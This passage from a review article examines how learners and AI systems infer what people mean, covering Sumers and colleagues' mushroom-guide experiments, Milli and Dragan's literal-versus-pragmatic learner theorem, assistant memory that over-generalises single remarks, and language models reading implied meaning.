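- After "I like JetBlue," the chances are reversed, and the belief is 0.82.

This gives the learner a way to vary its α from one message to the next, which Lin and colleagues' results suggest would help.

### Guiding tourists

Sumers and colleagues tested the theory with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. Every tourist was about to visit a patch that the participant could see, followed by zero, one or three unknown patches. Participants picked an instruction or a description from menus and never saw the tourists' results.

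As predicted, participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to those with more to visit. The researchers then passed the messages to several kinds of learner and measured each learner's future reward and regret. Future reward is the average reward in a new patch, where picking at random would earn 0 and perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. Regret is how much less reward a learner gets over 25 picks than it would by always choosing the best mushroom, when it can learn from its rewards as well as the message.

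| Learner | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The learner that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that was given it. Participants didn't follow the theory exactly, so allowing for several horizons fitted their choices better than relying on the tourist's real itinerary. The learner that was given the horizon did slightly better on regret, perhaps because the other learner's conclusions were less certain.

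The comparison also slightly favours these two learners, because the researchers chose the speaker's β to suit them, using the same messages as in the test. With other values of β between 1 and 10, the future reward of the learner that inferred the horizon ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, a wider spread than its lead of 0.03 over the learner that assumed a horizon of 4.

Taking instructions literally also increases regret. More than half of the participants' instructions named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them whenever they appear, even after it has learned from experience that spotted green ones are better. A pragmatic learner treats the instruction as evidence, so later experience can outweigh it.

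### True descriptions and useful exaggerations

Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic reading came from instructions. The learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more future reward than the literal learner on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

Pragmatic reasoning can add a lot to an instruction, because a literal learner doesn't know what to do when the named mushroom is missing. The loss on descriptions occurs because the model's speaker cares only about the listener's reward and is therefore willing to exaggerate. In the patch above, a guide with a horizon of 2 does best by claiming that spotted mushrooms are worth 2. This false claim makes the tourist more decisive and yields an average reward of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the best true statement in the table.

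People almost never did this. They usually chose the true value even when a false one would have helped the tourist more. A learner that expected them to care only about results therefore doubted accurate statements. After hearing "Spotted is +1", it still considered +2 quite likely. If it had taken the descriptions literally and reasoned pragmatically only about the instructions, its average future reward would have been about 0.97.

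Sumers and colleagues suggest combining their model with the older assumption that speakers try to inform. Lin and colleagues' model partly does this already, because it learns P_reward from how people with known preferences described those preferences. But the mushroom guides had exact values in front of them and could choose the true one without effort. People with vaguer preferences may exaggerate more, as when someone who flew Delta last month says "I never fly Delta."

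### Generalising too far

A learner that overestimates the horizon infers too much from an instruction. Suppose the guide says "Take the spotted red mushroom" in a patch with no green mushrooms. If the guide is thinking only of that patch, the learner can infer only that this mushroom is better than the other two. If the learner believes the guide is planning for many patches, it will conclude that red and spotted are the features to look for everywhere and may then pass over green mushrooms.

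Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated this mistake with speakers whose horizon was 1. Learners that assumed a longer horizon did worse than the literal learner. Learners that inferred the horizon drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this loss. The learner treats an instruction much as inverse reward design treats a written reward function, which explains the paper's title.

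These simulations suggest assuming a short horizon when in doubt, which would also fit Milli and Dragan's warning about learners that wrongly assume they are being taught. But in the experiment with people, assuming a horizon of 1 gave the lowest future reward of the four pragmatic learners, while assuming a horizon of 4 lost little reward. Only about a third of the tourists had a single patch to visit, though, so the longer assumption was more often closer to the truth. In an application where most requests concern one occasion, assuming a short horizon could easily work better.

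Averaging over horizons limits the damage from either mistake, provided that the learner starts with reasonable beliefs about the horizons and people's wording depends on the horizon they have in mind. If a traveller says "Book JetBlue" whether they mean one trip or every future trip, the learner can't tell from the wording which they mean. In the mushroom game, the guide's tastes also never changed with the occasion, and the horizon represented only how widely the guide was thinking.

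### Learning a lasting preference from several choices

Language models can learn to infer stable preferences with the right training. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a user over five rounds and showed them the user's preferred flight after each round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without such training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

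*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to recommend flights. One version learned to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other learned from the flights users actually preferred. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untrained model was close to chance. Training on the correct answers may work less well because the evidence early in a conversation often doesn't support them yet, whereas the Bayesian assistant's guesses are limited to what the few choices so far can justify.

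This task leaves out the problem of scope. The user's preferences never change, and every round is another booking for the same person.

### When an assistant remembers a single remark

Commercial assistants now keep notes about their users and apply them in later conversations. In January 2026 Google launched a beta version of Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant tailor its answers by combining information from a user's email, photos and other data. Google also described several ways this can go wrong. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of them. Another user buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother and gets suggestions for concerts. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) adds a parent who has hundreds of photos from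 a golf course because they love their son, not golf. In each case, as in the JetBlue problem, the user's behaviour has an explanation that doesn't carry over to the next request.

Researchers noticed this kind of error before assistants had much memory. *RLVF* (2024) studied models that learn from written feedback and then apply it to prompts where it isn't relevant. Its training method kept the model's behaviour on irrelevant prompts close to the original. With 100 pieces of feedback, this greatly reduced the problem and only slightly reduced compliance where the feedback did apply.

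Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how readily five models turn one remark into a general trait. While discussing a task such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. When the models then wrote notes for future use, they recorded the trait in 78% to 100% of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-6 Luna's note advised using "gentle, reassuring language" with this user, without limiting the advice to paperwork.

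Four of the five models left out important information more often in later answers on unrelated topics, by 5 to 14 percentage points. However, part of this increase came from simply having had an earlier conversation. Compared with the same conversation without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points. So the evidence that models over-generalise when they write notes is stronger than the evidence that these notes do harm.

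In a different part of the study, users asked for a two-line summary of a news article. In 45% of these conversations, GLM-5.3 Flash noted a preference for brevity, although the request was about one article.

### Deciding what to keep and when to use it

Some systems now sort requests before storing them. The robot in *CarryOn* (2026) has instructions not to save one-off wishes such as "no salt this time". *MindMemOS* (2026) divides corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation and those that should last. It doesn't store the first kind, and it stores the second with the conditions under which each correction applies. *TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into rules that have a stated scope and that the user can revise. In tests with simulated feedback, this substantially reduced repeated mistakes.

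These categories are a coarse version of the horizon. Unlike Sumers and colleagues' learner, a system that assigns each request to one category doesn't keep track of its uncertainty. *TellOnce* acknowledges that it depends on correctly interpreting when a user wants a requirement to apply. This is easy with "no salt this time" but harder with "no salt, please", which could refer to one meal or every meal.

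Even a real and lasting preference doesn't apply to every request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, treat this as another pragmatic inference:

P(what the user wants | request, memory) ∝ P(request | what the user wants, memory) × P(what the user wants | memory)

In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. Suppose that, before considering the request, the model's stored record of this preference makes it 80% likely that the user wants rhythmic music. If someone who wanted rhythmic music would phrase the request this way 2% of the time, and someone who wanted calm music would do so 50% of the time, the request lowers that probability to 14%. A literal approach would instead add the stored preference to the request and let the model follow it.

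People recognised that a stored preference was irrelevant in 86% of the cases where it was, while the four models Feng and colleagues tested did so in between 6% and 38%. Their pragmatic method fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of their scored pairs, and gave two suitable answers in only 4% to 18%.

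Models did better when they could choose from four prepared replies. In one case, a user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. A model can therefore recognise when a preference shouldn't apply and still follow it in its own answer.

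Models can also generalise too little. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed preferences less well when users expressed them indirectly, and had trouble applying preferences to new situations. Google gives the example of a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later. Making an assistant slower to form lasting conclusions would reduce overgeneralisation but probably make errors like this more common.

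How a system stores a request may matter as much as how it interprets one. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from 1,000 real conversations and asked models open-ended questions on the same topic but in a different scenario. Answers were on average 35% less varied, measured by entropy, when models used memory systems that extract or retrieve parts of past conversations than when they could read the whole history. This may be because a note such as "prefers JetBlue" omits the circumstances that would have shown how far the preference extends, or because a model reading dozens of old conversations is less influenced by any one of them. A system that keeps the original request beside its note can at least reconsider what the user meant when they next book a flight.

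## When the learner misjudges whether it is being taught

An assistant that infers a lasting preference for JetBlue from one booking has assumed that the traveller was telling it more than they were. Milli and Dragan studied this kind of mistake more generally, along with the opposite one, in which a learner takes teaching for ordinary behaviour. Freedman and colleagues found that some mistakes about a person's options do more harm than others, and Milli and Dragan similarly asked which of their two mistakes is worse. They proved a theorem that favours the literal learner, which treats all behaviour as ordinary. They then found that the literal learner did at least as well even with people who were trying to teach, for reasons that are still only partly clear.

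### Ranking the four pairs

The theorem applies to any common-payoff game, in which the human and the learner receive the same payoff. The payoff can be the reward they earn together or the accuracy of the learner's conclusions. U(human, learner) stands for the payoff that a pair can expect. The proof uses two definitions:

- A learner's strategy is a best response to a human if no other strategy would earn more with that human.
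- A human's strategy is an improving response to a learner if it earns at least as much with that learner as the human's previous strategy did.

The literal learner is the best response to the literal human. The pedagogic human makes an improving response to the literal learner, and the pragmatic learner is the best response to the pedagogic human. The theorem ranks the pairs as follows:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

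Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. The pragmatic learner is a best response to the pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with that human as the literal learner does.
2. The pedagogic human makes an improving response to the literal learner, so that learner does at least as well with the pedagogic human as with the literal one.
3. The literal learner is a best response to the literal human, so it does at least as well with that human as the pragmatic learner does.

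A literal learner paired with a human who teaches therefore never does worse than a pragmatic learner paired with one who doesn't. This holds even if the human teaches clumsily, as long as teaching is no worse than not teaching, but the learner must respond perfectly to the kind of human it assumes it is paired with. The proof also works at deeper levels of reasoning, for example if the "literal" human already plans for a simple learner and the "pedagogic" human plans for a learner that knows this.

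### What each mistake costs

We can quantify the ranking with the grass and pavement example. As before, the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human crosses it half the time and a pedagogic human always does. Suppose the robot's loss is the squared difference between the probability it gives to "grass is allowed" and the truth (1 if the grass is allowed, 0 if it isn't).

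With a literal human, the grass is allowed but the human takes the pavement in a quarter of cases. The pragmatic robot is then certain of the wrong answer and loses 1, for an average loss of 0.25. The literal robot still gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3, so it loses only (2/3)², or 0.44, in those cases, but it also loses (1/3)², or 0.11, in the half of cases where the grass is off limits. Neither robot loses anything when the human crosses the grass, so the literal robot's average loss is 0.167. The same method gives the other two figures:

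| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal human | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The losses follow the theorem's order. But the comparison between the two mistakes, 0.056 against 0.25, involves different people as well as different robots, and a robot can't choose whom it works with. Its designer needs to compare the robots within each row. The literal robot loses 0.056 more than the pragmatic one if the person teaches, and the pragmatic robot loses 0.083 more than the literal one if the person doesn't. If a share q of people teach, the average losses are:

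literal robot: 0.056 × q + 0.167 × (1 − q)

pragmatic robot: 0.25 × (1 − q)

These are equal when q is 0.6, so the pragmatic robot does better on average when more than 60% of people teach. This threshold depends on the robot's prior beliefs. It is 51% if the robot correctly believes the grass is allowed 10% of the time, and 85% if it correctly believes the grass is allowed 90% of the time.

In other games the threshold can be far below half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac responded to Milli and Dragan with a game in which a human adds one block to an unfinished structure, and then a robot adds another. For example, a square needs both blocks at the side, and an L needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. A literal human who wants the L is equally likely to place either block first.

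Suppose the robot initially gives the square a probability of 0.3. If the human puts a block at the side, the literal robot raises this to only 0.46, so it completes the L by putting its own block on top. If the human puts a block on top, the robot completes the L by putting its own at the side. It averages 1.4 points with both kinds of human. The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side as a request for the square and a block on top as a request for the L. It averages 2 points with a pedagogic human and 1.3 with a literal one, so it does better on average than the literal robot if more than about 14% of people teach. These scores still fit the theorem's ranking.

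This supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument that pragmatic robots give people more control. The drawback is that a literal human who wants the L and happens to start at the side will get a square.

### A test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan also tested the learners on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants, some just playing and others teaching. Each learner guessed from a demonstration which of the eight reward functions the person had. The literal learner assumed Boltzmann-rational play, and the pragmatic learner assumed the model with a teaching bonus, using the settings that had best matched the demonstrations.

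As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate when people were just playing than the literal learner was when people were teaching. The literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when people were teaching, which the theorem doesn't predict. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that teachers are better off with a literal learner, but the pragmatic learner didn't have the clear advantage it should have had with them.

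The result is consistent with the proof because the pragmatic learner was a best response to a model of teachers rather than to the real teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one. The real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in some way that affected the result.

Some of the people asked to teach may not have been teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught and the rest just played, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

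People might also switch between teaching and playing within a single demonstration. Milli and Dragan modelled this by mixing the two at every move:

P(move) = α × P(move if teaching) + (1 − α) × P(move if just playing)

An α of 0.5 fitted the teachers best overall, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1. This may be because the likelihood of a demonstration is a product over all its moves, so a single move to which a model assigns almost no probability can make the whole product tiny. Mixing in a small share of the other model prevents that.

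The best α also varied widely between individuals, with some people close to pure teaching and others close to ordinary play. The pragmatic learner was right 97% of the time in simulations where everyone had an α of 0.5, but 90% of the time when each person had their own estimated α. The variation between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the mixing itself did.

However, even at 90%, the pragmatic learner was more accurate than the literal one in these simulations. Mixtures can therefore explain why its advantage shrank with real teachers, but not why it disappeared. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal learner is more robust to these too. This is a reasonable reading, but it relies on one game and one model of teaching.

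The literal model can also be badly wrong. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), learners that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour did much worse with systematically biased people than learners that knew the bias. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes the person considered both will conclude that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

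### Better predictions, worse inferences

The teaching model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did, so it may seem odd that it didn't reveal more about what they knew. Milli and Dragan used a small example to prove that better predictions don't guarantee better inferences. Their example has two unnamed goals and three unnamed actions. To make it concrete, suppose that a person wants tea or coffee and reaches for a teapot, a mug or a coffee grinder. The data contain nine observations:

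| Goal | Teapot | Mug | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models make the same predictions about people who want tea but different predictions about people who want coffee:

| Goal and model | Teapot | Mug | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the observed actions given the goals. Its inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the true goals given the actions. The learner calculates these goal probabilities with Bayes' rule, starting from even odds between tea and coffee. Reaching for the teapot or the grinder reveals the goal under both models, so only the three reaches for the mug affect the inferential likelihood. When somebody reaches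 for the mug, model 1 assigns a probability of 1/2 to each goal, while model 2 assigns 1/3 to tea and 2/3 to coffee.

| | Predictive likelihood | Inferential likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 0.0033 | (1/2)³ = 0.125 |
| Model 2 | (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008 | (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148 |

Model 1 is four times better at predicting the actions but worse at inferring the goals. Milli and Dragan's paper gives the last figure as (1/3) × (2/3)³, or 0.099, which would reverse this conclusion. The exponent should be 2, because only two of the people who reached for the mug wanted coffee. With that correction, the conclusion holds.

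The example depends on a wrong prior, though. The learner assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, but six of the nine people wanted coffee. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, while model 2 overestimates how often coffee drinkers reach for the mug, and this error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the learner started with a probability of 2/3 for coffee, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128.

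The same problem can arise when the prior is right, because a model can gain predictive accuracy from behaviour that has nothing to do with the goal. Suppose two goals are equally common. People choose the route that suits their goal 80% of the time, and 90% of them loop back along the way, whatever their goal. Model A predicts the looping correctly but predicts that people choose the suitable route only 60% of the time. Model B predicts the routes correctly but predicts that only half of people loop. Model A gives the observed behaviour a higher probability than model B does (a geometric mean of 0.40 against 0.30), but it gives the true goal a lower one (0.55 against 0.61).

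Something similar may have happened with the coloured tiles. A model that accounts for teachers' loops and detours will predict their moves better, but it may still infer the colours incorrectly from those moves. Milli and Dragan suggest only that this gap between prediction and inference may help explain their result.

There are also conditions under which better models of people do help. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that

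expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person's real behaviour

The constant c measures how strongly the evidence favours one reward function over others close to it. The bound requires that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again at higher rewards. Hong and colleagues also proved that, without this kind of condition, a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible. But their proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes.

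The researchers tested the bound with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong landing target. The learner's error fell steadily as the researchers moved its model closer to the players' behaviour.

These findings are compatible with Milli and Dragan's example. The bound sets a maximum error, and a better model lowers that maximum but may not reduce the error in every case. The researchers also combined the ten players into one average player, so the test left out the variation between individuals that hurt the pragmatic learner in Milli and Dragan's simulations.

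### Estimating how much each person is teaching

An obvious remedy is to make the learner uncertain about whether it is being taught. In the grass example, suppose that 60% of people teach and the robot knows this. After seeing somebody take the pavement, it gives "allowed" a probability of 1/6. Its average loss is 0.083, compared with 0.1 for a robot that assumes either that everyone teaches or that nobody does. If nobody is in fact teaching, its loss is 0.188, still below the pragmatic robot's 0.25. Sumers and colleagues had similar success when their learner inferred a speaker's horizon instead of assuming one.

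Milli and Dragan tested a version of this remedy by giving the pragmatic learner the mixture model. The model predicted the teachers' moves much better, but the learner's guesses about the reward functions were no more accurate. The test used the same α for everyone, so estimating α separately for each person might still help.

A learner usually needs more than one demonstration to judge whether a particular person is teaching. If the robot starts with a 0.6 probability that the person is teaching, seeing them take the pavement lowers it only to 0.5, and seeing them cross the grass raises it to 0.75. The artificial learner in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) therefore waits for a pattern. Its tutor picks balls from a set in which purple is the most common colour. If the tutor makes improbable choices five times in a row, the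 learner decides that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and concludes that purple balls don't matter for the goal.

But a person who simply dislikes purple would produce the same pattern. More broadly, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner generally can't use behaviour alone to work out both what people want and how they pursue it. It has to assume one of these or get information about it from elsewhere.

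Feedback on the learner's mistakes can supply some of that information. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on following instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, and the natural guess was to match the previous stack. This guess was always right with one speaker, but right for only four of 12 incomplete instructions with the other, who could be trusted only on what the instructions stated. The models saw the correct structure after each attempt, so they could learn how the speakers differed.

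In one version of the task, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In another, they gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each question they asked. Asking always gave a model the missing fact, so guessing was better only if the model was more than 75% likely to be right. The best strategy was to learn which speaker was unreliable and question only that speaker.

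| Model | Drop in confidence with the unreliable speaker | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but almost never asked questions. The other two models questioned both speakers about equally often. When asked to compare the speakers, the models said the unreliable one left out more information, although both left out the same amount. These models are now about a year old, but the results suggest that a learner can detect a difference between people without using it.

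The 40 human participants who asked at least one question asked more often with the unreliable speaker (37.1% of trials) than with the reliable one (27.5%), even though nobody answered their questions.

### Training on people whose goals are known

Because prediction and inference differ, another remedy is to fit the model to the inferences it will be used to make. Milli and Dragan suggested this but warned that it is harder, because each score depends on the probabilities of all the goals the person might have had.

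Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the person. The training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. Ho and colleagues' demonstrations would be suitable, since the researchers knew which colours were safe for each participant. If loops over orange tiles usually came from people for whom orange was safe, the network can learn that connection without determining whether those people were teaching, playing or making mistakes.

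Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this method's inferences approach the best that the behaviour allows. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations permitted.

The guarantee applies only if people behave the same way when they use the system as they did in training. A network trained on volunteers who were asked to teach could make the same mistake as the pragmatic learner and treat owners who are just doing their chores as if they were teaching. Collecting the training data is also difficult outside the laboratory, because researchers have to know what people want before they can train a machine to infer it.

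### Making the learner easier to teach

Milli and Dragan end by suggesting that designers could help people to teach, instead of building learners that depend on a detailed theory of teaching. They add that simpler learners might be easier for people to understand.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) provides some support for making changes on the speaker's side. In its simulations, a listener used a message of one or two words to pick one of five pictures. One speaker planned for a literal listener, while the other expected a pragmatic listener and so used fewer words. The listeners had learned the words from examples and sometimes got them wrong.

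| | Speaker plans for a literal listener | Speaker plans for a pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% correct | 80.5% correct |
| Pragmatic listener | 85.6% correct | 81.2% correct |

The more explicit speaker raised accuracy by four to five percentage points, while pragmatic listening added less than one. Pragmatic reasoning helped more when listeners also used it while learning the words. In a separate comparison, those listeners reached 84.8% accuracy and literal listeners 80.7%.

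Studies with people suggest that literal learners aren't always easier to teach. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023), 30 people tried to communicate a text pattern to a computer by typing strings that matched it. They succeeded 95% of the time with a pragmatic system and 51% with a literal one, and 87% preferred the pragmatic system. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) tested eight people on a larger set of patterns and found success rates of 94% with a pragmatic system and 66% with a literal one.

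These users typed example strings only to communicate, whereas Ho and colleagues' demonstrators could cross a grid either to teach or just to reach the goal. Users may also be able to adapt to the system. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), an earlier study with 48 people, the computer displayed its best guess after every example, so people could see where the guess was wrong and choose the next example accordingly. Ho and colleagues' demonstrators never saw what a learner inferred from their moves.

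The literal systems were also simpler than Milli and Dragan's literal learner, which considers how likely a person's behavior would be under each possible goal. The systems only ruled out patterns that didn't match the examples and chose at random among the rest. Given the string "123-7890", such a system might return a pattern that matches any text.

The equivalent learner here would assume that people pick matching strings at random. It would already favour a pattern for phone numbers, because someone picking at random from all possible text would hardly ever type a phone number. The two pattern studies didn't test this learner with their users, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from assuming that people choose their examples to teach.

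## Language models and the unstated part of instructions

Researchers could run literal and pragmatic versions of the systems that worked out text patterns from examples and compare them. They can't separate a language model this way, because it learns from text in which people constantly mean more than they say, and nobody gives it a literal listener, a list of alternatives or a value of β. Bila and colleagues note that whatever such a model has learned about implied meaning lies somewhere in its internal representations. Researchers therefore have to judge how it interprets people by its behaviour, such as which answer it gives, what it does and whether it asks first.

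### Guessing a number from a clue

In 2023, Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no, and found that they did worse than people. Those models are long out of date. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game that allows finer measurements. A speaker sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and a listener uses the clue to guess the number. On a scale from "hot" to "cold", one speaker gave the clue "early winter" for 70, and listeners guessed 76 on average.

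The researchers recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses for 100 such problems. They then gave the best clues to models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and to DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The strongest models guessed about as accurately as people, even without reasoning step by step, and guesses from the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But people's guesses for the same clue varied more than the models' did, so a model can find the most likely meaning and still put too much probability on it.

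The researchers also added the Rational Speech Acts calculation, using the language model's own guesses as the literal listener. This didn't significantly improve the guesses, possibly because they weren't literal to begin with. If the model's first guess already accounts for why the speaker chose the clue, repeating that reasoning adds little. The calculation did help significantly when the models had to write clues, which suggests that they weren't fully accounting for what a listener would guess.

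### Training a model to compare alternatives

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to compare what a speaker said with what they could have said instead, as in the pond example. The method needs no human labels and no stronger model to learn from. For Qwen3-14B, it worked like this:

1. The model wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question about an implied meaning and a reference answer. It started from 1,000 topics, such as healthy meal preparation, and six kinds of pragmatic inference.
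2. The original model judged whether each item was clear and required pragmatic reasoning. The researchers kept the 3,000 items with the most confident approval.
3. The model answered these items with the help of a script, which told it to compare the speaker's words with plausible alternatives. A second check kept 2,816 answers.
4. The researchers removed the script and trained the model to produce the same reasoning from the question alone.
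5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each remaining problem and earned a reward for correct answers in the right format. The researchers left out problems that it already solved every time.

They also trained a version with a general instruction to reason about meaning in place of the comparison script. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests:

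| Test | Before training | Trained without comparisons | Trained with comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega: several kinds of implied meaning | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig: Ruis and colleagues' indirect replies | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA: names that stand for something else | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The full method raised the average by 5.5 percentage points and the version without comparisons raised it by 3, so the best estimate of what comparing alternatives adds is 2.5 points. On PragMega alone, the difference between the two versions is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either score. Park and colleagues found similar overall gains for Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. These are all fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence of how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain.

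The automatic check used to judge answers during training agreed with human reviewers on 80% of 100 examples, so the model probably learned from some wrong answers.

On PragMega, errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and errors from reading too literally fell from 30 to 15. But errors from inferring something the context didn't support did not fall. Practice at finding hidden meanings may not teach a model to notice when there are none.

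Extra reasoning can also make models read words more literally. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) attributes reasoning models' literal readings of "some" and "or" to the thinking they do before they answer.

### Combining words with actions

Words are often ambiguous until we see what the speaker is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a hybrid system, CLIPS, that keeps an explicit model of the person and uses a language model for only one part of it. The system assumes that:

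1. The person has a goal and plans the actions of both partners, as if one mind controlled them.
2. The person follows their half of the plan, making Boltzmann-rational choices.
3. If they speak, they mention a few important actions from the plan. The language model estimates how likely their exact words would be as a description of those actions.

Bayes' rule then combines the evidence:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan for the goal) × P(words | plan for the goal)

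Unlike the pedagogic human in Fisac and colleagues' game, this person doesn't work out what the robot will infer, which makes the calculation much easier. The robot also leaves its own past behaviour out of the evidence. Otherwise it might conclude, from having stood still so far, that the person's goal needed no help.

In one of the test games, a player wants one of several gems behind locked doors and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are several red keys. Suppose there are three gems, all equally likely at first. The numbers are invented:

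| Gem | Likelihood of the words | Likelihood of the player's moves | Belief from words alone | Belief from moves alone | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Neither kind of evidence identifies the gem, but together they favour yellow, so the robot should fetch the red key that leads there.

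In 30 of these puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from actions alone. Of the keys and doors it chose to help with, 97% were right, while a literal system that followed the words as efficiently as possible scored 65%. In a simulated home, where a person set out three plates and asked for "the forks and knives", the robot had to infer that it should bring three of each.

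The simulated people followed the joint plans that CLIPS assumes, which favours the method. But 100 human participants also judged what the player wanted in the puzzles, and their average judgments had a correlation of 0.93 with the system's.

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is practical with four gems but not with everything a person might ask for at home. It also can't ask questions. REVOIR, the conversational assistant described earlier, addresses both limits. The driving system QuickLAP also uses joint evidence, but to learn lasting reward weights.

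### Obeying the words and missing the purpose

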